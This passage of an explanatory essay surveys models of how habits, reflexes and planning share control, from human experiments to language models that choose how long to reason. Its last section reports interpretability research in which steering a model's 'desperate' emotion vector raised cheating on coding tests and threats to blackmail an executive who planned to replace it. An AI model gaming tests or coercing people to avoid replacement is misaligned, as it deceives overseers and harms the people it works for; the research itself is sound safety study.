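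Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, suggest that the weight on such reflexes depends on whether actions seem to make a difference. The Pavlovian system predicts reward from the cue alone, while the instrumental system predicts it from the cue and the action together. If actions matter, the instrumental system predicts better. If they don't, it tends to mistake chance differences between actions for real ones, and the simpler system does slightly better. The agent combines the two like this:

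value of an action = w × Pavlovian value + (1 − w) × instrumental value

w = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

L is the accumulated evidence that outcomes are uncontrollable, and w is the resulting probability that they are. After a reward, L changes by the logarithm of the ratio of the Pavlovian to the instrumental predicted chance of reward. After a trial without a reward, the same formula uses the predicted chances of getting nothing.

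Suppose pressing a button produces a reward 75% of the time. The instrumental system has learned this, while the Pavlovian system predicts 50% because it averages over pressing and not pressing. A rewarded press changes L by ln(0.50/0.75) = −0.41, and an unrewarded press changes it by ln(0.50/0.25) = +0.69. Since rewarded presses are three times as common as unrewarded ones, L falls by about 0.13 per press on average. Starting from L = 0.5, the value Dorfman and Gershman used, ten typical presses lower w from 0.62 to 0.31.

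If the button has no effect and the reward rate is 50% either way, a lucky run may lead the instrumental system to predict a 60% chance of reward for pressing. While it keeps that estimate, L rises by about 0.02 per press. The reflex therefore gains weight much more slowly when control is absent than it loses weight when control is present.

Dorfman and Gershman tested this online with coloured squares. For one square, pressing the space bar earned a reward 75% of the time, and for another, not pressing did. A third square, the decoy, changed how controllable the whole task was. In the low-control condition, the decoy paid off half the time whether or not participants pressed. In the high-control condition, pressing for it paid off 80% of the time. They measured the reflex by the *Go bias*, which is accuracy on the square that required a press minus accuracy on the square that required not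 pressing.

In the first experiment, 185 people each saw one type of decoy. In the second, 129 people saw both types, in separate blocks. The Go bias was larger under low control in both experiments, but the effects were small (d = 0.31 and d = 0.18). If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the first experiment's low-control group would show a larger bias than a random person from its high-control group about 59% of the time. In the second experiment, about 57% of people would show a larger bias in their low-control block.

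A model with a changing weight also fitted the choices better than one with a constant weight, even though it had one fewer free parameter. In both experiments, the probability that the changing-weight model was the more common of the two in the population exceeded 0.99. This is the experiments' most direct evidence that the weight changes within a single session. The Go bias also shrank with practice, as the changing-weight model predicts, but a constant weight could produce some of this decline because the instrumental values become more distinct as people learn.

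These results call for caution, partly because Dorfman and Gershman excluded about 30% of the people they recruited for poor accuracy, including anyone who scored below 30% in any one condition. Someone who pressed for nearly every square would fail the restraint trials, so this rule probably removed some of the people with the strongest reflexes. The tasks also involved no punishments, so they show how control affects the approach to rewards but do not test the effect on fear. Dorfman and Gershman also acknowledge a finding by Swart and colleagues that people learn faster from rewarded presses than from rewarded restraint. Part of the Go bias may therefore come from instrumental learning itself.

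### Signs of the weight in the brain, and a test with pain

If the weight is real, brain activity should vary with it. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, tested this with two older sets of recordings, each from about thirty people who had done a similar task with both rewards and punishments. They estimated each person's weight on each trial and compared it with the recorded brain activity.

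In the first set, theta activity, a slow electrical rhythm, was weaker over the middle of the frontal cortex when the estimated Pavlovian weight was high. This was expected, because earlier studies had linked this activity to the suppression of Pavlovian responses. The Pavlovian and instrumental values did not vary with the weight, so they can't explain this result. In the second set, a frontal region involved in stopping actions responded more strongly when people had to hold back, but only when the Pavlovian weight was high and holding back was presumably harder.

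Unexpectedly, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the Pavlovian weight, whereas most earlier research suggests that this region is more active when people feel in control. Support for a changing weight was weaker than in the original experiments, with a probability above 0.7. Gershman and colleagues could not examine the likely source of the theta rhythm because the scans did not cover it.

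The closest test of fear so far used virtual reality and electric shocks. In Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, 28 people saw jellyfish and had to either touch them or pull their hand back to avoid a shock. In the first half, two of the four kinds of jellyfish carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever people did. In the second half, the correct response avoided the shock 80% of the time.

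Mahajan and colleagues set the weight on fear with a simpler rule than the one based on controllability. They keep a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, multiply it by a constant, and cap the result at 1. With the constant of 6.5 from their simulations, an average error of 0.10 gives fear a weight of 0.65, and an average above about 0.15 gives it full control.

In a simulated grid with painful squares, an agent with this changing weight suffered almost as little pain as one with a constant weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps to reach its goal. An agent with a constant weight of 0.9 did worse on both measures, because it took so long to find the goal that it ran into more pain.

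The human results are less clear. Simple behavioural measures of fear bias showed no significant effect. The model with a changing weight fitted people's choices best, and still did when Mahajan and colleagues added reaction times. But uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so any other gradual change, such as people getting used to the shocks, could look like a falling weight. A version in which some jellyfish became less predictable halfway through would be a better test.

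The two rules also give different weights in some situations. Suppose a valve never closes by itself, and the robot's attempts to close it succeed half the time. Each attempt's outcome is hard to predict, so a weight based on prediction errors would stay high. But the robot has some control over the valve, so a weight based on controllability would fall. The second rule seems better for a maintenance robot here, because under the first the robot would keep retreating from a job that only it can do.

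### Can behaviour reveal the weight?

All these studies infer weights by fitting a model to choices, so a mistake elsewhere in the model can show up as a change in the weight. The clearest example comes from the two-step task, a popular test of planning introduced by Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. Each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. When a rare transition leads to a reward, someone who plans should switch to the other first choice, because it is more likely to lead back to the same second stage, while someone who relies on stored values should repeat the first choice that was just rewarded. People's behaviour showed both influences.

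Sharp, Dolan and Eldar (2023), in *Disrupted state transition learning as a computational marker of compulsivity*, showed that a pure planner can look like a mixture of planning and habit if it learns transitions too fast. Suppose choice A leads to the left stage 70% of the time and choice B leads to the right stage 70% of the time. The planner picks A, reaches the right stage and wins. If its learning rate is 0.6, its estimate that A leads right rises from 30% to 72%. That is higher than the 70% for B, so the planner picks A again, as a habit would. With a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate rises to 33.5%, and the planner correctly switches to B.

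Sharp and colleagues then fitted the transition learning rate and the weight on planning to data from 1,413 people. Each explained a separate part of how much people behaved like planners, so the weight was not just a by-product of faulty learning. More compulsive people learned these stable transitions too fast and also used them less for planning. This fits reasonably well with the finding that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder have a more uncertain planning system, because a planner whose estimates of the transitions kept changing would make more errors.

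The reply works less well for people who hardly plan, because if someone rarely uses a map, their choices contain little information about how they learned it. To check their method, Sharp and colleagues simulated people with known learning rates and tried to recover the rates from their choices. The true and estimated rates correlated at only 0.22 in the full sample, and at 0.61 among the 409 people with a high planning weight.

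A strong signal can be just as hard to tell from a high weight. The models in the jellyfish experiment have no separate parameter for how much a person dislikes shocks, so greater sensitivity to pain could show up as a higher weight on fear. Mahajan and colleagues accept that an instrumental system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly. In a related case, *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reports that monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on which action had been rewarded than on which picture had, and that a change in a different parameter could explain this without any fault in arbitration.

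A more basic objection is that habits and plans may not compete for weight. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that nobody knows whether the brain has an arbitrator. They also question the usual test for habits, which is whether a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The rat may have a habit, but it may instead be confused or have forgotten which food the lever delivers.

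As an alternative, they suggest that habits generate candidate actions, which an evaluation of the outcome then allows or blocks. In one experiment, rats learned to alternate between two actions, so the first action and its food always came before the second. After the rats had stopped responding, researchers gave them the first food without requiring an action. The rats then performed the second action rather than the first, which suggests that the food served as a cue for whatever usually came next, not as a reminder of how to get more of it. In related tests, when researchers made an action's food less attractive, the cue still selected that action, but rats performed it less vigorously.

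If people work this way too, a fitted weight of 0.6 on planning may reflect how often the evaluation blocks a habit. It does not mean that planning controls 60% of their choices.

### One process or two?

Some researchers doubt that there are two systems to weigh against each other. Much of the older evidence for a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one comes from reaction times. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed that this kind of evidence can be misleading in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. They asked 25 people to make 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones took 3.1, which might suggest that selfishness is intuitive.

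But people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and in this experiment they picked the selfish option 64% of the time. After Krajbich and colleagues took the strength of each preference into account, the difference in speed disappeared. They found the same in choices between money now and more money later. In a third experiment, they could reproduce, remove or reverse a difference in speed that other researchers had taken as a sign of intuitive cooperation by changing how much it cost to be generous.

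A single evidence accumulator can also produce what looks like a handover between systems. If the robot's accumulator starts closer to the threshold for fleeing, its fast decisions will favour fleeing, while its slow ones will depend more on the evidence, as if an alarm had acted first and a planner had taken over later. *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* found that people judging images were less biased when they took longer to decide, and that one accumulation process was enough to explain this.

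These arguments weaken claims based on speed more than they weaken the studies of reliability. The devaluation tests and the experiments on controllability rely mainly on what animals and people choose. Damage to different brain regions also shifts rats' behavior in opposite directions, which is hard to explain with one general process that gets better or worse. A published reply, *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), describes the first type of process as one that a stimulus triggers autonomously and the second as one that relies on working memory. By that definition, speed is at most a clue to which process is at work.

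Still, the systems are probably less separate than the equations suggest. Daw, Gershman and colleagues expected a signal in the ventral striatum to reflect only stored values, but it reflected both stored values and planning, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, a recent study of judgements under uncertainty, found that more and less reflective people differed in degree, with no sign that they used different kinds of process. Most of its conclusions about process come from exploratory analyses, so its support for a more integrated view is preliminary.

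A single accumulator is also compatible with two tendencies. The reaction-time model in the jellyfish experiment has one accumulator, which receives weighted values from both fear and instrumental learning. Evidence that people accumulate towards a threshold therefore does little to show how many systems supply the input.

More precise two-system models can predict more than a link between speed and intuition. In the serial model from *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, one system supplies evidence first, and the other takes over if the person hasn't yet decided. If both systems favour the same option and the first favours it more strongly, people should choose the more popular option faster than the less popular one. If the second favours it more strongly, they should choose the less popular option faster. A single accumulator with constant input and an unbiased start predicts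 equal speeds for both options in a given choice. But a biased start can also produce a difference, so researchers would have to vary the strength of each system's evidence separately to distinguish the models.

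## How the cost of thinking sets the weights

A planner can be perfectly reliable and still not be worth running. If the valve robot has closed the same valve a thousand times, its planner will probably select the movement that its stored values already favour, only a few seconds later. Arbitration by reliability ignores this delay, but in a second family of models, the agent deliberates only when it expects a better choice to be worth more than the time or effort.

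### What a better answer is worth

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, turned this idea into a rule. Their habit system answers at once, but it is unsure how good each action is, so it stores a range of possible values around an average. Their planner is slow, and they assume that it finds the true value. Before each choice, the agent does the following:

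1. It works out what it would gain from knowing an action's true value. Knowledge pays only if it changes the choice, either because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out to be better than the favourite.
2. It averages this gain over all the values the action might have. The result is the *value of perfect information*.
3. It multiplies its average reward per second by the seconds that planning would take. This is the reward it would lose by stopping to think.
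4. If the value of the information exceeds this cost, the planner evaluates the action. Otherwise the agent uses the stored average.

Softmax then picks an action from the resulting values.

Suppose the robot's stored average for TURN-VALVE is 6, its value for LEAVE is 5, and early in training the true value of TURN-VALVE is equally likely to be 3 or 9. Checking changes nothing if the true value is 9, but if it is 3, the robot switches to LEAVE and gains 2, so checking is worth 1.0 on average. If the robot normally earns 0.2 per second and planning takes three seconds, it forgoes 0.6 by checking.

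| Situation | Possible values of TURN-VALVE | Value of checking | Cost of checking | The robot uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 3 or 9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Its planner |
| After long training | 5.5 or 6.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Its stored value |
| Early in training, on a day when it earns twice as much | 3 or 9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Its stored value |

After long training, the robot's estimate of the value of turning the valve is still uncertain, but no value within that uncertainty would make it leave. On the busy day, its estimate is as uncertain as an untrained robot's, and it acts from habit because its time has become more valuable.

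### How habits take over

Keramati and colleagues used the rule to simulate experiments in which rats press a lever for a food that later becomes unattractive. After 40 training trials, planning was still worth the time it took, so the simulated animals stopped favouring the lever as soon as the food lost its value. In the group trained for 240 trials, planning time had dropped to zero after almost 100, so these animals kept pressing. Because the test delivered no food, their average reward then fell, and they gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The lack of food also brought the stored values of their options closer together, which made planning more useful. After a delay, the animals began planning again and their pressing declined.

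In this model, the rule predicts that practice shortens hesitation, because an agent that forms a habit saves planning time. Forming a habit saves no time in the uncertainty-based model of Daw, Niv and Dayan, where the planner runs even when the habit system wins. Rats in a maze pause at junctions and look from one path to the other, and they do this less as training goes on. In a task with changing rules, people take longer to start a response while working out the current rule than while applying it, although the movement itself takes just as long. Having more options also slows beginners but not well-practised people. The model reproduces this too, though its delay grows linearly with the number of options, while the human delay grows with the logarithm of that number.

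The two models disagree most clearly about a choice between two levers that deliver different foods. If both foods are equally good, even a little uncertainty could reverse the choice, so checking is still useful and the animal keeps planning. If one food is much better, Keramati's rule predicts a habit after long training, while Daw's model predicts continued planning. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the unequal case.

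The rule's main weakness is that it ignores how much information the planner has. In an unfamiliar building, the robot's stored values are uncertain, so the rule assigns a high value to checking and the robot stops to consult a map that is still blank. The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose the robot has driven safely down a corridor a thousand times, and an engineer then radios that the floor has collapsed. The planner now has this information, but the stored values haven't changed, so the rule doesn't call the planner and the robot drives on. Keramati and colleagues concede that their model cannot explain how a spoken warning shifts control, as it can in people. A designer could fix the first problem by including the planner's reliability in the calculation. To fix the second, new information must reach the arbitrator directly.

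Deciding whether to think is itself a kind of thinking, which also threatens a regress. Keramati and colleagues reply that a short formula gives the answer from numbers the habit system already holds. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, still find the calculation too demanding. They propose that the brain learns how much reward each system earns in each kind of task, and subtracts a fixed penalty for planning. For the robot, that would be a small table with one row per type of job, which takes almost no time to read.

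Planning can also be partial. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* found that people in a three-step task planned some way ahead and used stored values to estimate the rest, and that they planned less far ahead under time pressure. The cost of thinking may therefore set how far an agent plans as well as whether it plans at all.

### Do people plan more when more is at stake?

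People who weigh the effort of planning against its benefits should plan more when a good choice pays more, provided that planning improves the choice. In the original two-step task, planning barely improves choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found no reliable link between how much people planned and how much they earned (a correlation of 0.10 among 197 people), and found no link in simulated agents.

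They therefore built a version in which planning increases earnings. Each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships. Each ship always flies to the same one of two planets, and the amount of treasure on each planet rises and falls slowly. Someone who finds a lot of treasure on a planet and knows the routes will return there from either pair, whereas someone who relies on stored values learns only about the ship they just used. In this version, planning and earnings correlated at 0.55 among 184 people.

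Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then varied the stakes in both tasks. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether its rewards would count five times as much. In the new task, with 98 people, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 to 0.87 when the stakes were high (d = 0.32). If the changes follow a normal distribution, this effect size implies that about 63% of people planned more. In the original task, with 100 people, the effect was close to zero (d = 0.05), and the difference between the two experiments was significant (d = 0.35).

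These figures come from a version of the model in which every parameter could change with the stakes, so a change in another parameter was less likely to be mistaken for a change in the weight. One other parameter, the softmax temperature, was lower at high stakes in both experiments (d = 0.40 in each). People in the original task had evidently noticed the stakes, and they responded by choosing more consistently without planning more.

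A simple rule of thumb, such as "think harder when there's a lot of money involved", is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would have increased planning in both tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups were different people and the tasks differ in more than whether planning increases reward. In the original task, for example, a choice sometimes leads to the wrong place by chance.

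In *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022) found the stakes effect again in samples of 126 and 205 people. In the first sample, it also appeared in blocks where ships kept swapping destinations, though people planned less in those blocks overall. A cost-benefit rule explains the reduced planning, since keeping track of the routes takes more effort, but so does arbitration by reliability, since a map that keeps changing produces more errors. The stakes effect separates the two accounts better, because multiplying the rewards by five makes neither system more accurate.

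Kool and colleagues think that Keramati's rule doesn't readily explain the stakes effect either, because the rule depends on how uncertain the stored values are. Multiplying the stored values by five on high-stakes trials would also multiply the value of checking them. But the rule assumes that the planner is right, so this extended version would probably predict more planning on high-stakes trials in the original task too, where people showed no such increase. An agent that had learned how much planning earns in each task would distinguish between the two.

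This is evidence that people respond to the benefits of planning. The cost is less clear. It may be time, or the use of mental capacity that other tasks need, as Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) suggest. In one experiment that Kool and colleagues review, people who had to hold two numbers in mind during a trial showed virtually no planning on it, which fits the second idea. But Feher da Silva and Hare reported in 2020 that more detailed instructions led people to plan almost all the time in a two-step task, so some of what looks like an effort to save time or capacity may be confusion about how the task works.

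High stakes also seem to do little to overcome built-in reactions. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, 55 people did a task that sometimes required them to act against the pull of reward or the threat of loss. Larger stakes made them slower, especially when the built-in reaction conflicted with the correct response, but did not change the size of the bias. If that holds generally, offering people more money may get them to plan better but not to suppress built-in reactions such as flinching from flames.

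### When acting on the plan is the expensive part

In Keramati's rule, the burden is the thinking an agent does before it knows the answer. In many failures of self-control, the person already knows what to do but has difficulty doing it. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2004) built an economic model of this in *Animal Spirits*. An affective system, which covers emotions and drives such as hunger, favours one action, while a deliberative system with broader goals favours another. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of a later version, the affective system comes into play first, and deliberation then moderates it through willpower.

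Deliberation chooses the action x that maximises:

U(x) − h × [M(best) − M(x)]

U(x) is how good the action is as judged by deliberation. M(x) is how strongly the affective system motivates the action, and M(best) is the highest value of M among the available actions. The bracket measures how far the chosen action falls short of that maximum, and h is the penalty for using willpower, per unit of shortfall. The penalty rises when willpower is low, or when stress or another task occupies the mind.

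M(best) does not depend on the choice of x, so maximising this expression is the same as maximising U(x) + h × M(x), a weighted sum in which h is the weight on emotion. In this model, emotion carries more weight when a person's willpower runs out.

Take a human worker in place of the robot. The worker judges that it is best to stay 40 seconds and close the valve, while fear says to leave at once. Suppose deliberation's loss is the square of the seconds missing from 40, and fear's loss is the square of the seconds spent in the room, multiplied by the strength of the fear, a. The best compromise is then:

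seconds in the room = 40 / (1 + h × a)

With h = 0.25 and a = 1, the compromise is for the worker to stay for 32 seconds. If a long shift has used up the worker's willpower, the weight h rises to 1 and the compromise drops to 20 seconds. It also drops to 20 seconds if the worker is fresh but the fire is much closer, because the signal a rises to 4 while h stays at 0.25.

Suppose instead that a half-closed valve leaks as badly as an open one, so closing it fully is worth 1,000 points and anything less is worth nothing. Staying the full 40 seconds uses up willpower worth 1,600 × h × a points, so the worker stays if h × a is below 0.625 and otherwise leaves immediately. The fresh worker near a small fire finishes the job, while the tired one leaves without starting. Whether growing fatigue makes the worker retreat gradually or suddenly therefore depends on the job as much as on the person.

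Ozdenoren, Salant and Silverman (2006), in *Willpower and the Optimal Control of Visceral Urges*, add planning over time. Their agent has a limited stock of willpower and knows that restraint uses it up, so giving in a little now can be a sensible way to save some for later.

The idea that willpower runs down with use has not held up well. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues had 23 laboratories repeat a standard test of it with more than 2,000 people, and using self-control on one task had almost no effect on self-control in the next (d = 0.04). This result weakens Ozdenoren and colleagues' model more than Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's, which also lets h rise for other reasons, such as mental load. But because their equation is so flexible, an observer without a separate measure of h can explain any lapse after the fact by saying that h must have been high.

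### SOFAI

Engineers also have to decide when a slow algorithm is worth running. SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), an architecture from a group led by IBM researchers including Grady Booch and Francesca Rossi, has fast solvers, which answer from past experience, and slow solvers, which reason or search. A separate *metacognitive* module, which monitors the system's own problem-solving, decides whether to run a slow solver.

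A fast solver always goes first and returns a proposal with a confidence score. The monitor then quickly checks that score, the fast solver's record on similar problems, and the time and computing power available. If this check raises no doubts, the system adopts the proposal. Otherwise, the monitor estimates whether a slow solver's answer would be enough of an improvement to justify the extra time and computing power.

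This is close to Keramati's comparison, but a filter that takes little computation runs first. The filter is a practical answer to the regress problem because the system never performs the more demanding calculation on routine problems. In the valve robot, a fast solver with high confidence and a good record would close the valve without further calculation. A drop in confidence, perhaps because the handle is hotter than usual, would trigger the second stage.

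In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tested a version on the task of crossing a grid while avoiding penalties. The combined system made better decisions with fewer resources than either kind of solver alone. It also relied on the slow solver at first and shifted to the fast one as it gained experience, as the simulated rats did. This kind of grid is an easy test, however, because situations recur, which makes past success a good guide to future success, and because nobody is trying to make the fast solver overestimate its chance of success.

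### Language models that choose how long to reason

Since 2025, many language models have been able to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which often improves the answer but always takes more computation. Reasoning at length on every question is wasteful, so developers have looked for ways to use it selectively. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, came with a router that sent each ChatGPT request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on signals such as its difficulty and whether the user had asked for careful thought. With Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting in which the model determines when to reason at length, while the developer sets a general level of effort.

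*AdaptThink* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model can learn to decide whether to reason before answering. The gating signal is the first thing the model writes. If it starts with the marker that closes its reasoning section, it answers directly. Otherwise, it reasons first. Training rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for skipping the reasoning.

Suppose the bonus for skipping reasoning is 0.05 and a correct answer earns 1. The model then learns to reason only where reasoning raises its chance of success by more than five percentage points. On an easy problem that it solves 80% of the time directly and 83% of the time with reasoning, skipping earns 0.85 on average and reasoning earns 0.83, so it learns to skip. On a hard problem where the rates are 30% and 60%, skipping earns 0.35 and reasoning earns 0.60, so it learns to reason.

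Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Problem set | Reduction in length of responses | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 50.9% | 4.1 |
| MATH500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty) | 63.5% | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | 44.7% | 1.6 |

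On average, the model wrote 53% less and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to about half a problem. It is safer to conclude that the model saved about half its computation without losing accuracy. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, because a program can check every answer during training. When answers are hard to check quickly, the model has much less information from which to learn when thinking helps.

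The decision about how long to reason can also come after reasoning has started. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), Yang and colleagues interrupt a model at points where it seems about to change its line of thought and prompt it for a trial answer. They stop the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough. The method resembles an accumulator with a threshold and fails in a similar way when early confidence is misplaced.

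In AdaptThink, the same network produces both the short and the long answer, with the same learned parameters and the same training goal. No alarm routine scores the options differently, and no arbitrator multiplies two sets of scores, so a long chain of reasoning is not a separate deliberative process overruling an impulse. The reasoning is extra text that the network produces and then reads, and it can elaborate a first inclination as easily as correct it. GPT-5's router did choose between separate models, but before either had proposed anything, so there was no proposal to overrule.

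A researcher could test for something closer to overruling by having a model answer immediately, then letting it reason, and recording how often and in which direction its answer changes. A consistent change would show that reasoning works against some initial tendency, but not that the tendency was emotional in function, even in the sense used for the valve robot. To show that, the researcher would have to find an internal state that pushes the model's choices in a particular direction, then change that state while keeping the length of the reasoning fixed.

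## Emotion-like states that shift decisions in language models

A language model is a single network that reads the text so far and scores every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The model has no alarm routine, no separate planner and no code that weighs one against the other. If something in the network works like an emotion that gains and loses influence over decisions, it developed during training without anyone designing it, so researchers have to look for it in the network's internal activity.

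At each token, that activity is a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds to it. The list describes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts correspond to a direction. The further the activity lies along a concept's direction, the more active the concept is. Researchers can steer the model by adding more of that direction to the activity, then observe what changes.

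*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the reference point for later work. The team, who work at Anthropic, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's leading models at the time.

### From stories to emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and built an *emotion vector* for each in four steps:

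1. The model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels the emotion, without naming it.
2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all 1,200 stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions together.
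4. They removed the parts of the vector that also vary a lot in emotionally neutral conversations.

Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and that the average activity was (5, 5) for "afraid" and (2, 1) for all emotions. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A passage with activity (4, 2) then gets a fear reading of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, and one with activity (1, 2) gets 2.2. Steering adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activity, whatever the passage is about. At a steering strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the typical activity vector.

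The readings depend more on meaning than on wording. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers.

### What the model prefers

To see whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between every two of them in both orders, which makes 4,032 choices. From these, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating that chess players have. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of winning a comparison is:

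P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

This is softmax with two options and a temperature of about 174 points.

Activities that produced more "blissful" activity in the network tended to have higher scores (r = 0.71), and those that produced more "hostile" activity tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). To test whether the vectors caused these preferences, the researchers used each of 35 vectors to steer the model while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity that had been tied with another would then be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely tracked each vector's original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85), so the vectors influence the model's preferences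 as well as reflecting them.

Shifts of this size change the outcome when two options have similar scores, but not when the scores are far apart. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374 and the fraud scored 583. An extra 212 points would raise the fraud's chance of beating the tables from about 1% to about 3%. "Blissful" is therefore far from dominant, even at a steering strength of 0.5, which is very high compared with the experiments on misconduct that followed.

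The steering acted on the words that described each activity, so it may have changed how pleasant the activity seemed without changing how much weight the model gives to pleasantness. Similarly, a faulty sensor would make the valve robot's room seem cooler.

### Cheating and coercion

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested decisions with more at stake. In seven coding tasks, the model had to write a program to pass tests that it could pass only by cheating. One task required a function that adds up 100,000 numbers about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The model could report that the requirement was unreasonable, or it could cheat by using a formula that works only when the numbers rise in equal steps, as they did in the test lists, and gives wrong sums for other lists.

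In a staged scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company. It learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and came across compromising information about him, which it could ignore or use as a threat. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released one too often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the released model rarely makes such threats.

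At a strength of 0.05, steering had these effects:

| Steering | Threats in the staged scenario | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers raised "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1. Raising "calm" over the same range lowered cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

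The researchers chose these strengths and held them constant, so the table shows the effects of fixing the state at a given level, but not how often ordinary work pushes it that far. Some evidence suggests that the state also moves in the same direction by itself. In an unsteered run of the adding task, the "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, stayed high while the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the checks passed. In the staged scenario, the researchers ran six versions of the prompt fifty times each, and the versions with higher "desperate" readings generally led to more threats. But six prompts are few, and they may differ in other ways that encourage threats.

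Under "desperate" steering, the model's reasoning on the adding task looked composed and methodical even though it cheated. When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model cheated just as often, but its output included capital letters and open questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. A reader would have seen signs of strain only in the second case, which is one reason to monitor the vectors directly. In the staged scenario, however, the "desperate" vector made the reasoning visibly frantic.

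Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced threats, and steering away from "nervous" increased them, so bad decisions did not simply follow from negative emotions. Steering towards anger raised the rate of threats up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model revealed its information to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. This resembles Frijda's control precedence, in which a strong tendency weakens competing plans, except that here anger disrupted a plan for coercion.

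### What plays the part of the weight?

Steering raises a signal, and the corresponding weight would be how strongly the rest of the network responds to a given amount of that signal. A steering experiment can measure this weight roughly as a slope. In the staged scenario, steering by 0.05 towards "desperate" multiplied the odds of a threat by about nine, from 0.28 to 2.57. Across the coding tasks, changing the steering strength from −0.1 to +0.1 multiplied the odds of cheating by about 44, or by about 2.6 for each step of 0.05 if each step has the same proportional effect.

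The same push therefore had a larger effect in one situation than in the other, as if its weight depended on the context. The comparison is crude because the staged scenario used an earlier version of the model and because pooling tasks with different starting rates flattens the slope. Still, it shows how a researcher could separate signal from weight in a language model, by using the emotion reading as the signal and the slope as the weight. This separation is hard to make in people.

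The network's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so something else must make its responses vary. A likely candidate is *attention*, which draws information from earlier tokens in proportions it recalculates at every token. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words. When the model writes a story, for example, they reflect the characters' emotions. The researchers also trained a detector for a lasting emotional state. It worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little recognisable emotion.

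They suggest that the model may look up earlier emotional information when it needs it. In one test, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in exactly the same words. The difference between the two versions persisted in the later layers throughout the description of the party and was especially large just before the model's reply. If the valve robot worked this way, it would check its log before each decision, so its alarm would not have to keep sounding. The influence of an alarm from ten minutes ago would depend on how the robot used it during that check. Psi, by contrast, has a tank for each need, and an engineer can read the tank's level at any time.

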